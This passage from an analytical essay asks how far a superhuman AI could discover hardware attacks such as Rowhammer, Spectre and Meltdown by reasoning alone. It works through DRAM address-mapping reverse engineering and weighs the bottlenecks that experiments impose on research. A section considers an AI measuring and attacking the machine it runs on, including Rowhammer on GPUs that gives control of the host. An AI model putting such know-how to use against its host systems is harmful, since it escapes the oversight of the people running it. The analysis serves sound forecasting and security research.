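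A reader who knew every speciality would be well placed to make these connections. Schneier argued in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (2018) that processor flaws went unnoticed for 20 years because chip designers lacked the expertise to find them and the people who had it were busy with ordinary software. An AI could relieve that shortage of attention without being cleverer than those experts.

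It is harder to say how well current AI systems make such connections. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 17,000 cases in eight scientific fields. A model receives the papers that a later paper built on and has to predict the later paper's main insight. The researchers also trained a small model for the task. In 68% of comparisons, a separate model that predicts how often work will be cited rated the trained model's insights higher than those of the same model before this training.

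Finding the right papers is a large part of the problem, and this test supplies them. A field with 10,000 papers has almost 50 million possible pairs, most of which yield nothing useful. Kettle gave his models similar help by telling them which old technique to adapt. The test's main score also measures how closely an idea resembles a published one, so it is weak evidence about ideas that nobody has had yet.

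Combining facts produces false ideas as well as true ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. Arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, have to be observed, while systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, follow from rules. The researchers argue that discoveries don't fit neatly into either group, and place them on a frontier of statements that existing knowledge makes plausible but doesn't settle.

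If the statements a model proposes from this frontier have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is γ/(1 − γ). When γ is one half, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery, and when γ is 1%, it produces 99. A better reasoner can improve the ratio by using clues that others missed. But once it has used every clue, even exact probabilities can leave it unable to tell which of its ideas are true.

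### How many measurements does an unknown function need?

"That Alien Message" also states the basic limit on reasoning from evidence, which is that one extra bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A reasoner therefore needs at least n bits of evidence to pick out one of 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely possibilities.

The circuits that assign data to locations in a DRAM chip are a good example. A chip has several banks, and each bank can have only one row open at a time. To use Rowhammer effectively, an attacker needs rows in the same bank, but the memory controller scrambles addresses in a way manufacturers often don't document.

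A controller might use a linear function to turn 30 address bits into 3 output bits, which select one of eight banks. Linear here means that each output bit has its own list of address bits, and is 1 when an odd number of the bits on that list are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each of the 30 address bits may or may not be on each of the three lists, so the function has 90 unknown bits. There are therefore 2<sup>90</sup>, or about 10<sup>27</sup>, possible functions.

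If a researcher could choose each address and read all three outputs, 30 measurements would be enough. Each would use an address with a single 1 in it, and the outputs would show which lists contain that bit. If a measurement returned only one output, the researcher would need 90. If every function is equally likely, no plan can guarantee the answer with fewer measurements, because there are 90 unknown bits and each output reveals at most one.

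Real measurements are noisy, so suppose the researcher repeats each of the 90 measurements 1,000 times. If the computer runs 1,000 trials a second, this takes 90 seconds. Without access to the machine or any other evidence about it, a superintelligence would have one chance in about 10<sup>27</sup> of naming the right function, even after a century of thought.

In practice a reasoner would have other evidence, because engineers don't choose these functions at random. *Knock-Knock* (Plin, Casalino and colleagues, 2025) recovered the functions of ten machines. On one with an Intel Pentium processor, every output that selects a bank combined exactly two address bits. If the reasoner knew in advance that this was also true of the imaginary controller, there would be 435 possible pairs for each output, and about 82 million possible functions instead of 10<sup>27</sup>. The reasoner would then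 need at least 27 one-bit measurements instead of 90.

That is a large reduction, but a guess would still almost certainly be wrong. The assumption that each function combines a pair of address bits could also be wrong. On an AMD machine, Plin and colleagues recovered a function that combined 14 address bits, so a reasoner who had assumed pairs would have ruled out the right answer.

### Better algebra, same measurements

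Software can't read a real controller's outputs directly, so researchers time alternating reads of two addresses. If the addresses are in different rows of the same bank, the reads take longer because the controller has to keep closing one row and opening the other. *DRAMA* (2015) used this delay to recover the functions on machines whose wires were hard to probe.

DRAMA then tried candidate functions until it found ones that fitted the timings. According to Plin and colleagues, that search can take hours on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and they replaced it with algebra. If two addresses A and B share a bank, every output must be the same for both, so each output's list must include an even number of the bits in which A and B differ. If D marks the differing bits and M marks the bits on the list, then D · M = 0, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Every slow pair gives one such equation,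 and a computer can solve a large set of them very quickly.

The researchers also worked out how many random pairs are enough. With n address bits, k outputs, a share θ of misclassified timings and an accepted probability of failure ε, the number m should satisfy

m ≥ (2<sup>k</sup> / (1 − θ)) × log<sub>2</sub>((2<sup>n−k</sup> − 1) / ε)

For the imaginary controller, with no misclassified timings and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, m is about 300. This is higher than 90 mainly because only one random pair in eight shares a bank. Repeating each timing 1,000 times would take about five minutes in total. The result doesn't reveal how the controller numbers its banks, but an attacker doesn't need to know that.

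Knock-Knock finished within minutes even on a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory. Its better method saved hours of computation, but it still required the same first stage as DRAMA, timing random pairs of memory addresses.

A memory chip's part number isn't a substitute for measurement. Zhang and Harris (2026), in *Verified DRAM Address Mapping Reverse Engineering with Threshold Sweep*, point out that LPDDR5, a recent kind of memory, can organise its banks in several ways, so the part number doesn't necessarily reveal how many there are. They took 10 million timings on a small Nvidia computer and recovered seven address-mapping functions. They checked each one by removing it and testing how well the other six predicted which addresses shared a bank. If the removed function is real, the success rate should fall by half, and it did every time.

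Zhang and Harris also recovered four functions from a Raspberry Pi 4B. A year earlier, Plin and colleagues had recovered none from a Raspberry Pi 4. They saw no gap between fast and slow reads and concluded that the controller closed every row after use. The two machines may have had different memory or settings. But as with Fogh's test of Meltdown, one failed measurement didn't reliably show what was possible.

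### Three kinds of unknown

Even a very powerful reasoner could not work out everything about a chip from physics. A chip obeys known laws, but those laws don't determine which circuit Intel chose or where a defect formed in a particular memory cell. The reasoner could be missing a fact derivable from documents, a hidden design choice, or random variation between chips.

Some attacks, such as those on RSA and HAWK, can be derived from documents with thought and sometimes a lot of computation. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, calls such problems "intelligence-limited" and predicts that a superintelligence would be very strong at them. It also warns that knowing a system's rules doesn't always reveal their consequences. The rules of chess are complete, yet the best programs still have to search through moves. Similarly, researchers found flaws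 in the BOOM processor by simulating it, although its design is public. A superhuman reasoner might need less simulation, and it wouldn't need the physical chip.

Hidden design choices are different because somebody already knows what they are. Meltdown depended on one such choice. Outsiders can improve their guesses using patents, performance figures and the habits of a company's engineers, but anyone who assumed that AMD had made the same choice as Intel would have been wrong.

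Researchers also have to measure a design choice only once for each model. Plin and colleagues found the same memory functions on different devices of the same model, so an attacker could study their own device and use the result on someone else's. Once a researcher publishes such a result, anyone can look it up. AMD itself used to publish the functions for its older processors.

Reasoning alone can't predict random variation, such as which cells in a memory chip are weak, so an attacker has to measure each chip. "The Structure of Opacity" calls a problem "data-limited" when it depends on information that nobody has measured and that no amount of intelligence can supply.

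The number of times a program must open a row to flip a bit doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It varies between chips, but it also depends on the manufacturing process, so it was partly a fact about a whole generation of chips that was hidden from outsiders.

### Which access level did each attack need?

For each attack, the table gives the lowest access levels that would probably have been enough to suspect it and to confirm that it worked. "Documents" includes calculations based on them, and "ordinary machine" includes testing servers over the internet. These are judgements made in hindsight, and the second column makes the attacks look easier to suspect than they were, because a reader at the time would also have had good reasons to suspect many attacks that don't work.

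| Attack | To suspect it | To confirm it | What the documents left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty RSA signatures | Documents | Documents | How often real devices make a usable mistake |
| HAWK key recovery (one scheme) | Documents | Documents | Nothing essential |
| Buffer overflows | Documents | Ordinary machine | How a particular program arranges its memory |
| Format strings | Documents | Ordinary machine | Which programs use hostile text as a template |
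| Return-oriented programming | Documents | Ordinary machine | Whether common libraries contain enough usable code |
| Spectre | Documents | Ordinary machine | How to control predictions reliably |
| Meltdown | Documents | Ordinary machine | Whether forbidden values reach later instructions |
| Leaks from Apple's prefetcher | Documents | Ordinary machine | Which chips have it and what activates it |
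| Transient Scheduler Attacks | Ordinary machine | Ordinary machine | That AMD processors make "false completions" |
| Shared-parser confusion | Documents | Ordinary machine | Which servers share a parser |
| Rowhammer | Documents | Ordinary machine | How many openings flip a bit |
| RowPress | Documents | Laboratory, or perhaps an ordinary machine | How long a row must stay open |
| Column disturbance | Unclear | Laboratory | Whether it flips bits between normal refreshes |

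A superhuman reasoner could probably have suspected 11 of the 13 attacks from documents alone, but confirmed only two. Confirming most of the others would have required running a program on an ordinary machine. Access to a laboratory made the clearest difference for column disturbance.

Transient Scheduler Attacks are an exception in the second column because a search tool found the leaks before anyone had a theory of them. A patent or an odd timing result might have led a superhuman reader to suspect false completions, but no public evidence shows that such a clue existed.

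### Could anyone run the test on an AI?

A more direct approach would be to test how hard it would have been for an AI to discover Rowhammer or Spectre if people hadn't found them first. The test would have to focus on finding the idea, because writing the code is the easier part once someone has a short description of the flaw, as the outsider who reproduced Meltdown in a morning showed.

Revizor's random tests suggest that someone could find Spectre by collecting data from a processor and looking for patterns, without reasoning from first principles. But Revizor's developers had already decided to check the cache, and an AI tested in this way should have to make that decision for itself.

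The main difficulty is contamination. Any current model's training data includes many accounts of Rowhammer and Spectre, so the model could repeat the answer while appearing to reason towards it. *InquiTree* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. It tested AI agents on research problems from 30 papers, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended. The later papers may also have been harder, but familiarity with the earlier ones is an obvious explanation.

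One solution is to train a model only on older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder, the developers planned a larger model for the summer of 2026 and want to know whether such models can anticipate later discoveries. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

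Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same discovery to argue that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. Einstein had few observations to work from, so Zahavy doubts that finding patterns in data can explain how he did it. Finding Spectre probably took a smaller jump, because its main ingredients had already been published. In some runs, Kettle's system came up with the general idea behind shared-parser confusion, so a model can at least sometimes get from one odd result to a broader explanation.

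For Rowhammer the training data would have to end in 2011, and for Spectre and Meltdown around the start of 2017. There is far more text from before those dates than from before 1931, but it would be difficult to keep later knowledge out. AI Beat (2026) reports that talkie contains some information about Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War despite its cutoff. Such general information might not affect many tests, but the Rowhammer test would be spoiled by a single sentence about bits flipping when a program reads nearby rows of memory.

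Researchers could also test models on minor vulnerabilities instead of famous attacks. Many of these vulnerabilities have attracted little discussion, and new ones keep appearing after each model's training data ends. Kettle's technique avoided contamination in a similar way because it was unpublished. But minor vulnerabilities are usually variants of known attacks, so success on them wouldn't show that a model could have found Spectre.

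A useful version of the test would compare a model that has only documents with one that can also run programs on a computer of the period. Researchers would have to record every attack the models proposed, because listing Rowhammer among 500 ways memory might fail would be much less impressive than ranking it in the top five. However, the model that can run programs might be able to test all 500.

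### The computer an AI runs on

An AI already runs on a computer, which is the main equipment most of the attacks in the table needed. If the AI can execute programs, it can time memory reads and check for flipped bits. Even a web page may be enough, since *Rowhammer.js* (2015) demonstrated bit flips caused by JavaScript, the language web pages use. Zhang and Harris also list Rowhammer attacks on desktop computers, cloud servers and phones.

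The graphics cards that AI systems often use are vulnerable too. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two teams independently flipped bits in the memory of Nvidia cards from the Ampere generation and took full control of the host computer. The attack works only if a memory protection called IOMMU is off, as it is by default.

A superhuman reasoner could therefore take measurements as well as read. On a suitable machine, it could take the 90 measurements in the earlier example in a minute and a half, so it would have little reason to try to deduce the results instead.

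But a language model doesn't get this access just by running on hardware, because producing text doesn't let it time a memory read or choose where its data goes. It needs permission to run code, and the quality of its measurements depends on where the code runs. *HOMARD* (2026) notes that the gap between fast and slow memory reads becomes coarse and unsteady in browsers and other restricted environments, and disappears on memory controllers that make all reads take the same time. Plin and colleagues also needed special privileges to learn which physical addresses they were reading. An AI without those privileges might have to rely on functions that someone else had measured on the same model of computer.

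The AI's own computer is also only one example. An AI running on an AMD server in 2017 could have tested for Meltdown flawlessly, correctly concluded that its processor was safe, and learned nothing about the Intel processors in other machines. To find column disturbance, it would probably have needed someone to switch off the memory's refresh and heat the memory.

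## How much faster would discovery go if thinking cost almost nothing?

Even a superhuman reasoner would have needed an experiment to confirm 11 of the 13 attacks compared in the previous section. How much the experiments would slow it down depends on how long they take compared with the thinking, and on how many have to wait for another's result.

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. The same is true of a research project. Suppose experiments take a share f of the project's time, thinking takes the rest, and the two don't overlap. If thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

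1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

In a 50-week project with ten weeks of experiments, for example, f is 0.2. Thinking ten times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it only 4.8 times faster. Instantaneous thinking would still leave the ten weeks of experiments, so the speed-up can't exceed 5. In general the limit is 1/f, which is 100 if experiments take only 1% of the time.

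A better reasoner would also waste fewer experiments. If it needs one experiment for every k that people would have run, the limit rises to k/f. With k at 10 and f at 0.2, the limit is 50, and the 50-week project takes one week.

Three examples give some evidence of how large k can be. For ProcReverser, k was about 3 compared with a single AI agent. Discarding hopeless tests early cut Revizor's testing time by a factor of about 90. But k was close to 1 for working out how a computer assigns addresses to memory banks, because better algebra saved hardly any measurements.

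The value of k also has an upper limit. For the imaginary memory controller in the previous section, one clue about the design reduced the minimum number of measurements from 90 to 27, so k could not exceed about 3.3 without another clue.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists handle this question with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common one is

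P = (a × E<sup>θ</sup> + (1 − a) × T<sup>θ</sup>)<sup>1/θ</sup>

Here P is the rate of progress, E is the amount of experiment, T is the amount of thinking and a is the weight on experiment. The number θ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If a is 0.2 and E and T both start at 1, P is also 1. The effect of raising T to 100 while E stays at 1 depends on θ. If θ is −1, progress becomes 4.8 times faster, exactly as under Amdahl's law. If θ is −½, it becomes 12.8 times faster, and more thinking could never make it more than 25 times faster. If θ is +½, it becomes 67 times faster, and more thinking would keep increasing it without limit.

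The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a function of this kind to whole fields of research. He cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median θ of about −1. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not hold for machines. But Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, and economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

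Jones's limits are higher than Amdahl's because researchers can move money from one task to another. If thinking takes 80% of a budget and then becomes free, they can spend five times as much on experiments. With θ at −1, the limit becomes 1/f<sup>2</sup>, where f is now the experiments' share of spending. In this example, the limit is 25, compared with Amdahl's 5. For a field in which machines currently account for a third of spending, Jones calculates that infinitely capable AI could make progress up to 225 times faster if it took over 90% of the research tasks people now do, but at most 4 times faster if it took over only a quarter of them.

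*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether thinking can substitute for experiments in AI research. Because these experiments mostly consume computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff, using how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of the two as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. An elasticity above 1 means that extra thinking can largely make up for scarce computing, while one below 1 means that progress eventually stalls without more computing.

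Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on whether they counted raw computing or experiments near the size of the best models. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the models also grew, so the price of a experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Counting those experiments gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is effectively zero. If the second estimate is right, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

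Neither figure is reliable. The data covers only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, for lack of a better estimate, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models.

Even a firm answer about AI research might not apply to computer attacks. AI experiments get more expensive as the models grow, whereas a test for Meltdown took a few hours on a desktop computer and would have cost about the same some years earlier. That should make experiments less of an obstacle in security. But AI companies experiment on systems they built and can inspect, while outsiders often have to measure a processor to learn how it was designed.

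### Which experiments can run at the same time?

If thinking took almost no effort, discovery would speed up more where researchers can run their experiments in parallel. Revizor's search across security boundaries took 88 machine-days. Most of its random tests don't depend on each other, so with 88 suitable machines it would have taken about a day instead of two weeks. Cloud companies rent out many of the processors that such a search would test.

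Other experiments have to run in sequence because each result determines what to try next, as when Horn reconstructed Intel's jump predictor. If each test were short, this would barely delay a fast reasoner, since 20 rounds of a one-minute test take 20 minutes. But if every round required a new circuit board that took a month to make, 20 rounds would take at least 20 months, and more money might not shorten that.

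Memory research is partly in this position. A laboratory with enough boards and heaters can test many memory modules at once, but someone has to build the equipment, buy the modules and plug them in. An AI could direct all this work but would still need people or robots to do it.

Researchers may also have to wait for the hardware to exist. Nobody outside Apple could have measured the prefetcher in the M1 chip before Apple sold it, even if they had suspected the prefetcher was there. The manufacturer can simulate a design before building it, but simulation is slow.

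Access to the target can be the slowest part of the research. Kettle limited his system to less than one request per second to each website, so more computers would not have let him test any one site faster. Researchers may not get permission to test a bank's servers or a military system at all. Faster thinking or more computing power would do little to shorten these delays.

Most projects combine several of these. If experiments take 20% of a project's time, and 90% of that work can be spread over as many rented machines as needed, the experiments then take 2% of the original total time. The maximum speed-up rises from 5 times to 50 times.

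### How large was f for Rowhammer and Spectre?

The histories of Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown contain enough dates to estimate f roughly. The experimental times in this table are guesses, because no one recorded the hours spent testing. Building equipment counts as experimental time.

| Period | Length | Guess at experimental time | Estimated f | Limit, 1/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer: from the oldest vulnerable module (2010) until engineers traced the failures (mid-2012) | 100 weeks | 1–2 weeks, using laptops | 0.01–0.02 | 50–100 |
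| Rowhammer: from the start of work on the test platform (2011) until the university group first submitted its paper (May 2013) | 120 weeks | 70–95 weeks | 0.6–0.8 | 1.3–1.7 |
| Spectre: from the publication of Flush+Reload (2014) until Horn's report (June 2017) | 150 weeks | 2–4 weeks | 0.01–0.03 | 40–75 |
| Spectre: from Horn's first reading of the manuals (April 2017) until his report | 5 weeks | 2–3 weeks | 0.4–0.6 | 1.7–2.5 |
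| Meltdown: from Fogh and Gruss's conversation (August 2016) until the Graz team's test (December 2017) | 70 weeks | Up to 1 week | Up to 0.014 | At least 70 |

The estimates depend far more on the starting point chosen than on the guesses that go into them. Once Horn was working on Spectre, testing took perhaps half his time, and instantaneous thought would have saved him only a few weeks. If the period instead starts when someone could first have found Spectre, testing took up a tiny share of it, and better reasoning might have saved almost three years.

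Applying Amdahl's law here assumes the rest of that time was spent thinking, but for most of it hardly anyone was thinking about these problems. If thinking had taken almost no time or money, people could have examined thousands of questions that nobody had time for. That would have helped much more than speeding up the few people already working on processor flaws.

The low values of f also rely on hindsight, because they count only the time spent testing the idea that turned out to be right. If a reasoner in 2010 had thought of 20 equally plausible ways for memory to fail and had to spend a week testing each, experiments would have taken 20 weeks out of 119. That raises f to about 0.17 and lowers the limit to 6. With 20 laptops, though, the reasoner could have run all the tests in the same week.

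The estimates for Spectre and Meltdown also leave out the earlier experiments on caches and the kernel. An AI starting from scratch would have had to repeat some of those experiments.

### Was ingenuity the scarce input?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or capital. A field short of data may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The other limits Amodei lists include the speed of the physical world, systems too chaotic to predict, and laws or customs that slow people down.

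He nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times to learn things they can't deduce. The number of rounds times the length of each round sets a minimum time for a project, though many projects could run at the same time.

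Amodei looks for signs that a field is held back more by a lack of ingenuity than by a lack of experiments. The signs are that the same few people make many of the discoveries, that the discoveries could have been made years earlier, and that successful projects often start small or as afterthoughts. His main example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use that system to edit genes.

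The history of computer attacks shows the same signs. Researchers explained the format-string flaw ten years before anyone published an attack that used it, and Fogh did most of his processor research after hours. Kocher had shown that timing could reveal RSA keys long before he worked on Spectre. In memory research, repeated success is weaker evidence of ingenuity, because Mutlu's group, which found both Rowhammer and RowPress, also had test equipment that few others had.

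Amodei expects the limits to loosen over time, because intelligent systems can invent better instruments and ways around a shortage of data. Revizor's improved tests are consistent with this, but waiting for a manufacturer's next chip seems harder to avoid.

### Would slow experiments stop progress from accelerating?

A delay can slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued this in 2026 about AI systems that improve AI. Critics had objected that such systems would run short of training data. Forethought accepts that the shortage would cause delays, but argues that it would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Two successive improvements that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and one and a half, so the second would still be four times as fast as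 the first.

This works if the delay multiplies the length of each step. A delay that adds a fixed amount of time to each step limits how fast progress can become. Suppose three successive steps would take 4 months, 1 month and a quarter of a month, but each also requires a 3-month experiment. They then take 7, 4 and 3.25 months, and no later step can take less than 3. The pace of progress rises for a while and then levels off, as Amdahl's law predicts.

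Both kinds of delay occur in security research. Forethought's argument roughly holds if a better reasoner halves the number of tests at each step, because experiments then take less time along with the thinking, but it doesn't hold if every step depends on a new generation of memory chips. The article is also about training data rather than measuring hardware, and it concedes that a shortage of computing for ever-larger training runs could plausibly block the acceleration. That shortage is closer to the problem an outsider faces with a processor or a memory chip.

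### More ideas than scientists can test

Scientists already report some of this imbalance. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of scientists with records of how people use Google's AI. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists in the same survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

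The scientists were reporting their own impressions, and they were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most didn't report a growing backlog. But the direction is what we would expect from Amdahl's law when ideas become faster to produce and tests don't become faster to run. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a month gains nothing from having a hundred to choose from, unless it can tell which ones are better.

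Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking is also harder in some fields than in others. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, but checking a prediction about a protein means making the protein and testing it in a living system.

Kettle's system had no such backlog, because an automatic check could judge all 30,000 of its ideas. Research on web servers and processors therefore seems better placed than biology to benefit from ideas that are easy to generate. Research that requires heating memory chips and controlling their refresh is more like biology.

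Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the company also modelled what would happen if AI did every part of research that isn't physical. In this model, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work.

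Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 2.5 times for a field with f at 0.4. Anthropic's estimate may be higher because its model keeps the research budget constant, so money saved on thinking can pay for more laboratory work. With AI's current abilities, the model gives much smaller gains, about 2 times in computing and 1.4 times in chemistry. It doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses.

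So far, scientists don't use AI mainly for ideas. Radar Digital reports that only 4.2% of the scientific sessions in Claude involved generating ideas or hypotheses, though the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered this the most important activity for new discoveries. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of 1,819 academic users, similarly found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Liao, Shan and Chatterji warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks stay slow. Yet 98% of their survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The warning and the expectation can both be right, since a project that becomes twice as fast may then be close to the limit set by its slow tasks.

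### Delays outside the laboratory

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on limits unrelated to AI's abilities. They argue that a new technology changes the world only as fast as people and institutions adapt to it, which usually takes much longer than inventing it.

Faster thinking would not have removed every delay in the Rowhammer and Spectre histories. Almost two years passed between the university group's first Rowhammer work at Intel and its publication, partly because a conference rejected the paper. Horn reported Spectre seven months before the public announcement, and companies prepared their defences in the meantime. Faster thinking might have improved the paper or the patches, but it wouldn't have changed the date of the next conference or made every customer install an update.

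These delays apply much less to an attacker, who doesn't need a reviewer's approval or a customer's cooperation. If thinking took almost no effort, the time needed to find an attack could therefore fall by more than the time needed to protect everyone from it. This matters most for attacks that an attacker can confirm on an ordinary computer, because a defender may have to wait for new hardware. When Rowhammer became public, no software update could change the memory chips people had already bought.
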